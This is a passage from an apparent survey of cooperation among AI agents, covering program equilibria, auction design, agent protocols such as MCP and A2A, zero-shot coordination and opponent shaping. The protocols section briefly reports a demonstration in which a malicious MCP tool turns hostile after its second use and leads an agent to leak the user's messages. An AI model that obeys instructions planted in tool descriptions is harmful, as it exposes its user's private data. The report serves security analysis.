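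FairBots can therefore cooperate even if their code differs, and they never cooperate with a program that defects against them, as long as the proof system is sound. The original version assumes an unlimited search for proofs, which no computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* gives a version of the argument for programs with limited resources. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) emphasises that proofs can also work between programs written in different languages.

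A more direct method is to run the other program and copy what it does. But two programs that do this can simulate each other endlessly, which is the problem reflective oracles were meant to avoid. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a remedy that Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019. With a small probability, say 1 percent, the program cooperates without simulating the other. The rest of the time, it simulates the other program's play against it and makes the same choice.

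When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one of them cooperates without running a simulation. Every program further up the chain then copies that choice, so both cooperate. With a 1 percent chance of stopping at each level, this takes about 100 levels on average. A program that always defects would exploit this unconditional cooperation 1 percent of the time and earn an average of only 1.05. The simple version fails with three players because each program simulates two others, each of those usually simulates two more, and the number of simulations tends to grow at every level.

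### Cooperation on a similarity score

Full access to a partner's code is rare, and it is awkward for neural networks because at least one network would have to process another as large as itself. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a single number can be enough. In their model, each developer submits a policy that receives only a noisy score for how different the two policies are.

In the simplest example, each policy is a threshold, and it cooperates if its score is at or below that threshold. The score is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus a random number from 0 to 1, drawn separately for each policy. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate.

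Suppose one developer lowers its policy's threshold to 0.9. The policy now defects 20 percent of the time, which raises the developer's average payoff by 0.2. But the gap between the thresholds has risen to 0.1, so the other policy defects 10 percent of the time, which lowers the first developer's average payoff by 0.3, for a net loss of 0.1.

With the right score, this method can support the same outcomes as full transparency. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that it can narrow the choice of equilibrium in symmetric games where each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, regardless of what the other player does. If the score meets some natural conditions, such as being lowest for exact copies, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but the players have a clear best option and no reason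 to argue over how to divide the gains.

Similarity-based cooperation is harder to learn, though it can survive further training if the agents practise first. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which each network scored −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. The networks took turns learning to respond to each other. In all 26 runs that started from random settings, they generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, each network first practised against copies of itself and against random policies, and the networks reached partial cooperation in 26 of these runs. The average score over the 28 runs was −2.77, and the networks unlearned some of the cooperation they had after practising.

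### When similarity misleads

Two agents can share a program and still behave differently. Copies of a language model may have different instructions, such as one to buy at a low price and another to sell at a high price. They may also choose partly at random. If two copies each cooperate with probability one half and draw independently, their choices match only half the time. Once an agent knows its own odds, it learns nothing more about its partner from the result of its draw.

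An agent can correct some of these mistakes in repeated play, but not when it meets its partner only once. In the example from Meulemans and colleagues, a single mismatch rules out the hypothesis that the partner is an exact copy, so the agent loses little before it stops cooperating.

Similarity can also spread doubt. Hofstadter describes a game in which each of twenty people can take a sure $100 or hold back. If everyone holds back, each gets $1,000, but if anyone takes the money, those who held back get nothing. Holding back is worthwhile only if each of the other nineteen has more than about an 89 percent chance of doing the same. A player who hesitates slightly has reason to think the others are hesitating too, which is a reason to hesitate more. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and worries that it may affect quick thinkers more than slow ones.

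Agents also have an incentive to fake similarity. In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, a fake copy that defects earns 6 from a genuine cooperator, while genuine copies earn 4 from each other. If a fraction f of apparent copies are fakes, an evidential agent that cooperates expects 4(1 − f), and one that defects expects 1, because genuine copies will defect along with it. It should therefore keep cooperating until three-quarters of the apparent copies are fakes. Agents gain from faking similarity up to that point, so an easily faked label such as "same model as you" would be a poor basis for trust. The result of Oesterheld and colleagues depends on their assumption that the similarity score is credible.

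Code is harder to fake, but only if the agents can verify that the code they read is the code that will run. Someone could show a partner CliqueBot and then run a program that always defects. Agents that were better at reading code would still have this problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of a partner's code, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that language models that submit programs to each other can reach approximate program equilibria. In both cases, the rules of the game guarantee that the program an agent reads is the one that runs. Outside such a game, a trusted third party could hold both programs and run them itself, but the agents would then be relying on the third party and its rules more than on their similarity.

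## The case for agreeing on the rules of interaction first

When a third party runs both agents' programs under fixed rules, the agents don't need to understand each other as well. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin built an approach on this idea in *Rules of Encounter* (1994). They imagined engineers from rival companies meeting to agree on an interaction protocol, a set of rules for what agents may say and do to each other and what happens as a result. Each company would still build its agent to serve its own interests. The engineers would look for rules under which a self-interested agent does best by behaving simply and honestly, so it doesn't have to work out how the others think.

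One of their settings is a pair of delivery agents that can trade letters before they set out. Suppose both agents have letters for the same two villages, which lie in opposite directions. The round trip is 10 units long to the far village and 6 to the near one, so each agent would travel 16 units alone. Under one possible rule, the agents choose the division of work that maximizes the product of the distances they save, and toss a coin to break ties. Each then visits one village, chosen by the coin toss, so each expects to travel 8 units.

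This rule rewards lying. One agent can claim to have an extra letter for a place beyond the near village, which would make that trip cost 12. If the liar takes this trip, it appears to save 10 and its partner saves 6. If the agents swap trips, the liar appears to save 12 and its partner saves only 4. The first arrangement gives the larger product of savings (60 against 48), so the liar always gets the near side. The liar then delivers the real letters and turns back, spending only 6.

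Suppose instead that a lottery picks one agent to carry everything, with odds that give both agents the same expected saving. Two honest agents again expect to spend 8 each. But an agent that invents the extra letter appears to have more work of its own, so the lottery picks it 64 percent of the time, and it spends about 10.2 on average. Rosenschein and Zlotkin proved that agents cannot gain by inventing or hiding deliveries under such lotteries, as long as an extra delivery never adds more to a long round than to a short one.

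### Auctions where honesty pays

Economists call this kind of work mechanism design, and its best-known example is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

Suppose an item is worth 100 to an agent, and the winner of the auction pays the highest rival bid. If that rival bid is 80, a bid of 100 wins the item for a gain of 20. Any other bid above 80 has the same result, and any bid below 80 gains nothing. If the highest rival bid is 120, a bid of 100 fails to win and costs nothing, while a bid high enough to win would lose the agent 20. So bidding 100 is best whatever the others do, because the agent's bid determines whether it wins but doesn't affect the price it pays.

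An agent in this auction doesn't need to know how many rivals it has, what they want or whether they are rational. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, it needs to know all three. If each bidder's value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a common maximum, the equilibrium bid is half the agent's value against one rival, two-thirds against two and ten-elevenths against ten. These bids are optimal only if the rivals calculate theirs the same way.

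Search advertising tested the two designs on a large scale. GoTo, later called Overture, began selling places beside search results in 1997, and each advertiser paid its own bid per click. Benjamin Edelman, Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz illustrate the consequences with an example in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (2007). The top slot gets 200 clicks and the next gets 100, and a click is worth $10, $4 and $2 to three advertisers. The second advertiser bids $2.01 to beat the third, and the first bids $2.02 to beat the second. The two keep outbidding each other until about $3, when the second does better by dropping back to $2.01 and taking the lower slot. The first then drops to $2.02, and the cycle repeats. Advertisers used software to rebid, so these cycles could run quickly.

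In 2002, Google adopted a second-price rule, under which each advertiser pays the bid just below its own. In this example, the rule ends the cycle and makes honest bids an equilibrium. But when several slots are for sale, it doesn't guarantee that honest bidding is best. Edelman and colleagues point out that if the lower slot gets 199 clicks, the first advertiser earns $1,200 by bidding honestly and $1,592 by bidding low enough to come second. In 2019, Google's exchange for display advertising switched from second-price to first-price auctions. By then, publishers often offered one slot through several exchanges and took the best result, so a sensible bid in one auction depended on the others. A rule that makes honest bidding best in one auction may not do so when that auction is part of a larger system.

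### Handing the move to a mediator

Parkes and Wellman treat the prisoner's dilemma similarly, adding a mediator, a third party that each agent may let choose its move. If both agents use the mediator, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that agent. The table uses the payoffs from the first section.

| First agent / second agent | Cooperate | Defect | Use the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
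| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |
| Defect | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Use the mediator | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

Using the mediator is a best response to every choice the partner can make. It earns 6 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, the same as defecting in both cases. Against a partner who also uses the mediator, it earns 4, while defecting earns only 1. The agents can therefore reach 4 each without predicting each other, reading each other's code or believing that they are alike.

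Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent that is certain its partner will defect gains nothing by using the mediator. But if there is any chance that the partner will use it, the agent does better by using it too. This makes mutual defection much less of a worry than in the repeated game, where an agent that expects defection loses by cooperating.

A binding contract can go further. Suppose two agents agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay that partner 3. Defecting on a cooperator now earns 3, less than the 4 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector also earns 3, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Each agent therefore does strictly better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. For the contract to work, someone must be able to see who defected and collect the payment.

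### Conventions and shared signals

In many encounters the payoffs don't need to change. The agents only need to know which equilibrium to play, and a convention can settle that. If the developers of hunting agents publish the rule "hunt stag", and each expects the others to build it in, an agent has good reason to think its partner will hunt the stag with probability above three-quarters. Publication matters because it makes the rule common knowledge among the developers.

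A shared signal is a convention with a random element, like the traffic light that produced a correlated equilibrium at the crossing. It is useful when the agents have to do different things, a case that reasoning from similarity handles badly. For example, when two airliners are on a collision course, their computers exchange messages so that one tells its pilots to climb and the other tells its pilots to descend. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its choice, so neither computer has to reason about which aircraft ought to give way.

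A convention can help agents choose among a game's equilibria, but it can't create a new one. Even with a published rule to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, every agent does better by breaking the rule. Promises have the same limit. An agent that plans to defect in the prisoner's dilemma earns 6 instead of 1 if it can talk its partner into cooperating, so its promise to cooperate deserves little trust. A promise to hunt stag in the stag hunt is more credible, because an agent that secretly plans to catch a hare earns 3 whatever its partner does and gains nothing by lying.

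Conventions also move some of the bargaining from the agents to the developers. If rival companies' agents do better under different conventions, someone still has to choose between the conventions, but only once.

### The agent protocols of late 2026

The protocols that AI agents now use set far fewer of the rules of interaction than an auction or a mediator does. Four of the main ones cover how agents use tools, communicate with other agents and handle payments.

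| Protocol | Current specification | Responsible body | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | 2026-07-28 | Agentic AI Foundation | How an agent calls tools and data sources, and how it gets permission |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | 1.0 (release 1.0.1) | Agentic AI Foundation | How agents find each other, pass on tasks and return results |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | 0.2 | FIDO Alliance | How an agent proves what its user authorised it to buy |
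| x402 | – | x402 Foundation | How one program pays another over the web |

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and contributed it to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). The Linux Foundation formed the Agentic AI Foundation that month with founding contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, according to the new foundation. MCP's maintainers report close to half a billion downloads a month in their release notice (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The July version makes each request self-contained, so servers no longer have to store session data, and features the maintainers retire will keep working for at least twelve months.

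Google launched A2A in April 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), A2A moved to the foundation on August 17, 2026, and has backing from more than 150 organisations, including direct competitors. The latest release, 1.0.1, corrects errors in the text of the March specification, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *[A2A 알아보기 1편] A2A 프로토콜* (2026). Organisations that back A2A do not necessarily use it. In November, Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, counted only 5 of 22 AI firms using it.

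The payment protocols are newer. In April, the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, took over AP2 from Google and a related framework from Mastercard (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing the payment rules, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a second group on how agents prove whom they act for. In July, the Linux Foundation launched the x402 Foundation, with 40 members, to oversee a standard that Coinbase contributed (Linux Foundation, 2026).

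To see how the protocols work together, suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $200 on a tent. The agent looks up a seller's "agent card", a file at a standard web address that lists what the seller's agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in. It then sends a request, which can open a task. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), a task is always in one of nine defined states, such as working, completed or waiting for input, and an illegal step, such as cancelling a finished task, produces a named error. The seller's side must check the caller's permission on every operation, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). It can also sign its card so that buyers can detect tampering.

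AP2 governs the payment. The user first signs an "open mandate", which sets limits on the purchase and names the agent's cryptographic key. The seller signs the final checkout, and the agent signs a "closed mandate" tied to that exact checkout. Ordinary code, with no language model involved, then checks the purchase against the user's limits. The rules forbid the agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, to keep it from approving several purchases under the same mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* justifies these precautions by stating that "the Agent itself is a potential attacker".

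All these checks would pass even if the agent paid $199 for a tent that the seller would have sold for $120. The protocols establish that the user allowed the purchase and the seller agreed to it, but they give neither side's agent a reason to reveal the worst price it would accept. An auction held over A2A could provide that incentive, but its designer would have to add it.

Current protocols also do little to ensure truthfulness. A signature on an agent card can show who issued the card, but not whether its claims are true. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) found that MCP let servers claim any permissions. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server offered a tool that looked harmless at installation, then switched to hostile instructions after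 the tool's second use. Its tool descriptions then led the agent to expose the user's messages. Both analyses predate the July version of MCP, which tightened the checks on who issues credentials, but the maintainers' list of changes includes no test of whether a tool does what its description claims.

Signed records may still encourage honesty indirectly. AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, so a seller that ships the wrong goods could face a refund claim it cannot easily deny. The specification does not cover how such disputes would be decided.

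The protocols also leave open what agents may assume about each other's reasoning, and in A2A's case this is deliberate. An agent can see its partner's card and the progress of the task, but not the partner's model, memory, tools or plan. Companies can therefore let their agents work together without exposing how the agents work. But two copies of the same model could meet over A2A without being able to confirm that they are copies, which rules out most cooperation that depends on similarity or readable code.

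### Experiments with different rules

Experiments suggest that changing the rules can change what agents do even when the agents stay the same. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites 2022 work by Andreas Haupt and colleagues in which agents that learned by trial and error cooperated more once they could write formal contracts with each other. The contracts shifted rewards between the agents according to what they did, much like the payment of 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. Haupt and colleagues also proved that if the choice of contracts is rich enough and everyone can observe everything, every equilibrium in which agents plan sensibly at each step of the game with contracts gives the best total payoff.

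Real contracts are rarely that complete. People fill the gaps with shared norms and the prospect of future business. *An Economy of AI Agents* asks how developers could build agents that do the same. It notes that such informal arrangements usually rely on payments, while today's agents typically pursue narrow goals they cannot trade with one another, such as the number of customers served.

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues varied whether five language-model agents sharing a lake could talk to one another. The lake began with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decided how much to catch, and the remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons. The agents could together take 50 tons a month indefinitely, but each could gain in the short run by taking more than its 10-ton share. Most models exhausted the lake even when the agents could talk between catches, and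 the agents overfished more when they could not. Promises were not binding, but the agents met every month, so breaking one could have consequences.

A market's rules also affect how well agents trade. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had language-model agents shop for simulated customers while other agents sold for businesses. The best models came close to the highest possible total benefit when the market's search function showed them the right businesses, but did much worse when the search was less ideal. All the models strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as better quality. A market could remove this advantage by collecting all the offers before showing any of them, as a sealed-bid auction does.

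The models in the last two studies are now well behind the best, so the size of these effects may have changed. Bansal and colleagues' result is still a useful warning for mechanism design, because the proof that honest bidding is best assumes that bidders pick their best option. A designer who relies on that proof needs to know whether the agents do so.

### False names and fresh starts

Rules that work for a fixed set of agents can fail when one agent can pose as several. In a second-price (Vickrey) auction for a single item, extra bids under false names can only raise the price the agent pays, but with more than one item they can lower it. The standard generalisation of Vickrey's auction to several items charges each winner the amount by which its presence reduces what the other bidders get.

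Suppose an agent values two items at 6 each, and its only rival will pay 8 for the pair but nothing for one alone. If the agent bids honestly under one name, it wins both items and pays 8, the value its rival loses. Suppose it instead bids 6 for each item, using a different name for each. Without the first name's bid, the best total value for everyone else would be 8, from selling the pair to the rival. With that bid, the others get 6. The first name therefore pays 2, as does the second, and the agent gets both items for 4 instead of 8. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara proved in 2004 that no auction of this kind can both rule out gains from false names and always give the items to those who value them most.

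New identities cause a different problem because they let an agent escape a bad reputation. For example, agents might play the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner each round and refuse to deal with anyone who has ever defected on a cooperator. If an honest agent earns 4 per round and each round has a 60 percent chance of being followed by another, it expects to earn 10 in total. But if agents can change names freely and everyone trusts newcomers, an agent can defect, earn 6 instead of 4, change its name and defect again.

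An entry fee can stop agents from defecting and then returning under a new name. Defecting gains an agent 2 now, and there is a 60 percent chance of another round, for which it would need to buy a new name. The fee must therefore be at least 2/0.6, or about 3.3. Honest newcomers also have to pay this fee, which is a third of their expected earnings. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick concluded more generally that where names are cheap, communities have to treat newcomers with suspicion, which harms the honest ones. They proposed that a trusted body issue each participant a single name that the participant cannot replace.

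AI agents make both problems worse because a developer can start thousands of them at almost no cost. *An Economy of AI Agents* observes that people and firms have legal identities that let them sign contracts and go to court, but AI agents do not. It discusses two remedies. One is to register each agent to a person or company that is responsible for everything it does, although the law seldom holds people liable for acts they could not have foreseen. The other is to make agents legal persons, as corporations are, with their own assets that a court could seize.

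Permanent records can also have drawbacks. An agent that broke a contract by accident might never find another partner, and trade may become concentrated among a few agents that happened to build long records early. Records that agents can falsify are a greater danger. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites a 2025 model by the economist Harry Pei in which agents can manipulate their records. Cooperation in the model always breaks down if agents stay in the market for a long time, but it can sometimes survive if they stay for a medium length of time.

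### Mediators and outsiders

Someone also has to run the mediator, and an agent that hands over its move must trust that operator to follow the published rule. A dishonest operator could betray either side. An auctioneer in a second-price auction has a similar temptation. If the two highest bids are 100 and 80, the auctioneer can invent a bid of 99 and collect an extra 19. Bidders who suspect this will bid less than their true values, because truthful bidding is no longer their best strategy. The foundations that now govern agent protocols reduce the risk that one company will rewrite the rules to suit itself, but they do not run every service that applies those rules.

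Competition between mediators doesn't solve the problem by itself. If one agent uses the first mediator and its partner uses the second, each mediator has only one client and defects, so both agents earn 1. The agents must then agree on a mediator, which is again an equilibrium selection problem. A single dominant mediator avoids the mismatch but gains a great deal of power over everyone who depends on it.

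The mediator in the prisoner's dilemma protects its users from agents that stay outside by defecting against them, but other protocols can become dangerous when only some participants follow them. In July 2002, two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. The collision-avoidance system told the crew of a Russian passenger jet to climb and the crew of a cargo plane to descend, but an air traffic controller told the passenger jet to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller, the cargo crew obeyed the system, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. The cargo crew's choice was right only if the other crew was following the same rules. An agent that may meet agents outside its protocol therefore needs a way to judge what its partner will do.

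## The case for modelling the partners an agent actually has

An agent that can predict what its partner will do can choose the best response without assuming that the partner is equally rational. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to play each move with probability one third, which breaks even on average against any opponent. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) point out in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that nobody wins a tournament that way. The winner of a 495-person championship in Toronto in October 2005 said he didn't believe in "planning your throws before you meet your opponent" and had tried to read his competitors' minds.

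Shoham and colleagues questioned how researchers judged learning rules. Most results showed that a rule converges to an equilibrium of the one-round game when every agent uses it. A designer can learn little from this about how much an agent earns by using the rule, or how well the rule does against agents that use a different one.

Convergence can even be a bad sign. In one of their examples, the first player chooses a row and the second a column.

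| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

In one repeated game, the first player chooses up or down and the second chooses left or right. Down earns the first player 1 more than up, whatever the second player does. But if the first player keeps choosing down, the second learns to choose left, and they earn 2 and 1. If the first player keeps choosing up, an attentive partner learns to choose right, and they earn 3 and 2. Shoham and colleagues conclude that an agent among other learners cannot separate learning from teaching. A low-regret rule doesn't account for teaching because it takes the partner's moves as given.

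Shoham and colleagues sort research on multi-agent learning into five agendas. Researchers may want to compute equilibria, describe how people learn, find learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other, coordinate a team that shares one goal, or design an agent that earns as much as possible for itself. Convergence matters to someone computing an equilibrium, but it is not a goal in itself for someone designing a self-interested agent, because that agent's success depends on which opponents it is likely to meet. Shoham and colleagues still expect two programs that play rock-paper-scissors for long enough to end up near the equilibrium, which is an even mix of the three moves.

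The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the article in 2007 with several replies. In *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2007) answered that only some of the agendas matter to economics. In *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, Tuyls and Parsons (2007) brought in the study of how strategies spread through populations. In *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, Stone (2007) objected that AI researchers face a wider range of learning problems than game theory can usefully frame.

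### Coordinating with strangers

In 2010, Stone and colleagues posed the problem of "ad hoc teamwork", in which an agent joins unfamiliar teammates and learns about them as they work. In a harder version, zero-shot coordination, the agent has no time to learn about its unfamiliar partner, whose developer has prepared it for the same situation.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game with ten levers to illustrate the difficulty. Two agents each pull a lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with its training partner. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so another developer's agent will probably settle on a different one. Two agents trained separately in this way match one time in nine,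 for an average score of 0.11.

In each training game, Other-Play randomly relabels everything that could be swapped without changing the rules, separately for each player. An agent that always pulls "lever three" now matches its partner only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is the only one that relabelling cannot move, so both agents learn to pull it. They score slightly less in training than self-play agents do, but eight times as much with strangers.

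Hu and colleagues also tried Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited number of hints to tell each other about colours and ranks. Self-play agents turn these hints into private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes how a hint of "blue" can come to mean "play your first card from the left". In one pair of separately trained agents, a hint of the fifth colour meant "discard your first card" to one and "play your second card" to the other. Other-Play shuffles the colours, so a code that depends on a particular colour stops working.

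| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra training task in which agents learn to guess whether a card is safe to play. It helped agents playing with unfamiliar partners slightly more than Other-Play did, and combining the two helped most. Card prediction may have had the edge because it kept agents' attention on the literal meaning of hints.

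Twenty members of a board game club then played with two of the programs. They averaged 15.75 with an agent that combined both methods and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with versions of itself that differed only in their random starting point, so an agent's score with near-copies of itself is evidently a poor guide to its score with people.

Other-Play removes only the codes that break a symmetry on its designer's list. A rule such as "a hint of any colour means play your fifth card" survives the shuffling of colours because it treats them all alike. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that Other-Play agents tend to signal a playable card by hinting its rank, which doesn't help a partner that expects colour hints. Hu and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the partner's developer uses Other-Play too, so developers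 still need a convention for how to train their agents.

### Playing among people in Diplomacy

Some games require an agent to know human customs, which relabelling cannot teach. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together, and a player rarely gets far without help from the others.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained agents entirely by self-play for versions of Diplomacy without conversation. Their agent was superhuman in the two-player version, where the zero-sum guarantee applies. With seven players, self-play produced a style that was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. They took this as strong evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria. An agent trained only against copies of itself learns which favours those copies return and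 which moves they treat as threats. People may interpret the same moves differently, and six of them can gang up on a player they misunderstand.

Meta's later agents anchored their search to human play. They first learned from past games how likely a person is to choose each move. The search then gives each move a probability proportional to

h × e^(u/λ),

where h is the human probability, u is the move's expected payoff and λ sets how tightly the anchor holds. Suppose people choose a cautious move 90 percent of the time and a bold one 10 percent, and the bold one is worth 1 more. With λ at 1, the search chooses the bold move 23 percent of the time, and with λ at 0.2, 94 percent. A move with the same advantage that people choose once in 100,000 games would still be rare with λ at 0.2, at about 0.15 percent.

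The same formula also predicts the other players, who optimise imperfectly and act partly from habit. Diplodocus, which Bakhtin and colleagues introduced in 2022, used a range of λ values to predict their moves and low values to choose its own. In 200 games with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus each averaged a higher score than any person who played more than two games. Cicero, which also negotiated in English, played 40 games in an online league that year. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than once.

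Anchored search needs a large record of how people play. No such record exists for most encounters between AI agents, and even an accurate model of people may not predict what an unfamiliar program will do.

### Shaping what a partner learns

If a partner is still learning, an agent can try to influence what it learns, as the stubborn row player did. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a learning rule, LOLA, based on this idea.

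Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable parameters of the two agents' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. The symbol ∇₁ means the rate of change as θ₁ varies, and ∇₂ the same for θ₂. A naive learner treats its partner as fixed and moves in whichever direction raises its own payoff, so the first agent would change θ₁ by δ∇₁V₁, where δ is its step size. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is a naive learner about to take a step of η∇₂V₂, and aims for a high payoff after that step. Its update is

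change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first agent shapes its partner's learning through the second term. The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much the first agent would gain from a change in its partner's strategy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the first agent's strategy changes the direction of the partner's next step.

In a simplified repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. The partner cooperates with probability b. After each round in which the partner cooperates, the agent cooperates with probability r, and otherwise it defects. The agent's average payoff per round is 3b − rb, and the partner's is 3rb − b.

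Let r be 0.2 and b be 0.5. Raising r lowers the first agent's payoff by 0.5 per unit, so a naive learner would reciprocate less. But the partner's gain from cooperating more is 3r − 1, which grows with r. If η is 0.1, the shaping term, η × (3 − r) × 3, is 0.84. This outweighs the direct loss, so a LOLA agent reciprocates more. Once r passes one-third, the partner starts learning to cooperate.

The result may still be very unfair. These two agents stop adjusting only when r is one-third and b is 0.8. The LOLA agent then earns about 2.1 a round, while its partner earns 0, the same as under mutual defection. Theorists call this kind of strategy extortion. An extorting agent returns just enough cooperation to keep its partner cooperating.

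Pairs of LOLA agents cooperate more than pairs of naive learners. Foerster and colleagues tested both in a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The naive pairs averaged −1.98, and the LOLA pairs averaged −1.06, usually by learning tit-for-tat.

### When both agents shape

Each LOLA agent in such a pair wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces some of LOLA's failures to this mistake. Both agents press ahead, each expecting the other to give way.

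A second-order agent could assume that its partner uses LOLA, a third-order agent could assume a second-order partner, and so on, much like level-k reasoning. Foerster and colleagues found no reason to switch from LOLA to a second-order agent in the prisoner's dilemma. Against a LOLA agent, another LOLA agent earned −1.04 and a second-order agent earned −1.17.

In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tested whether adding orders of reasoning leads agents to predict each other's updates correctly. They measured how far each agent's update was from the one it would make if it predicted its partner's update correctly. In a simple test game where agents expected each other to take large steps, this error grew from 128 for LOLA to 131,072 at the sixth order. With steps a tenth as large, it shrank from 0.08 to 0.000002.

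COLA trains two neural networks to produce updates that are each correct given the other, which avoids working through ever higher levels of reasoning about each other's learning. More than one such pair can exist, so the problem of equilibrium selection returns, this time as a choice between learning rules. The agents that Willi and colleagues trained with COLA also did not discover tit-for-tat, although their combined payoff was close to the best possible.

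Another approach drops the explicit model of how the partner learns. Agents trained with M-FOS, a 2022 method, learn by trial and error how their behaviour affects the partner's later behaviour. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), these agents rediscovered extortion strategies that theorists had identified only within the previous fifteen years.

### Language models as shapers and partners

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) extends shaping to language models by pairing two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B. One copy retrained after every 20 rounds to raise its own payoff. The other, the shaper, retrained only after seeing its partner go through five such updates. Shaping harmed the partner in the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents' interests diverged. Two ordinary learners ended up with 1 each per round, while a shaper earned 3.96 and its partner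 0.10. Shaping helped the partner in a stag hunt, where their interests coincided. Ordinary pairs settled on hare in 90 percent of runs, but with a shaper, both agents learned to hunt the stag and earned 3.96 each.

Agents may not need a special shaping rule to learn to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, which predict what comes next from everything so far, on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Half of each agent's matches were against another learner, and the rest were against randomly drawn simple strategies that react only to the previous round. The agents had to work out whom they faced during the match. They learned to cooperate with each other, but when Weis and colleagues revealed the partner's identity or removed the simple strategies, they learned to defect.

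Weis and colleagues argue that an agent that adapts during a match is open to extortion, so other learners learn to extort it, and that when two extorters meet, each pushes the other toward cooperation. To check this, they trained an agent against a frozen adaptive one, and it learned to extort its partner. They then trained two such extorters against each other, and the pair became cooperative. Meulemans, a member of the team, also developed self-predicting agents that reach cooperation through beliefs about similarity. The agents in this study need only uncertainty about their partner and practice with varied partners.

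In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) worked with larger models that could talk. In their main game, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other, and they must exchange messages to find out who values the coins more. Two greedy agents split the coins evenly and average 27.5 each. If the coins always go to the agent who values them more, the average is 50. Every model the team tried became greedy under ordinary reinforcement learning.

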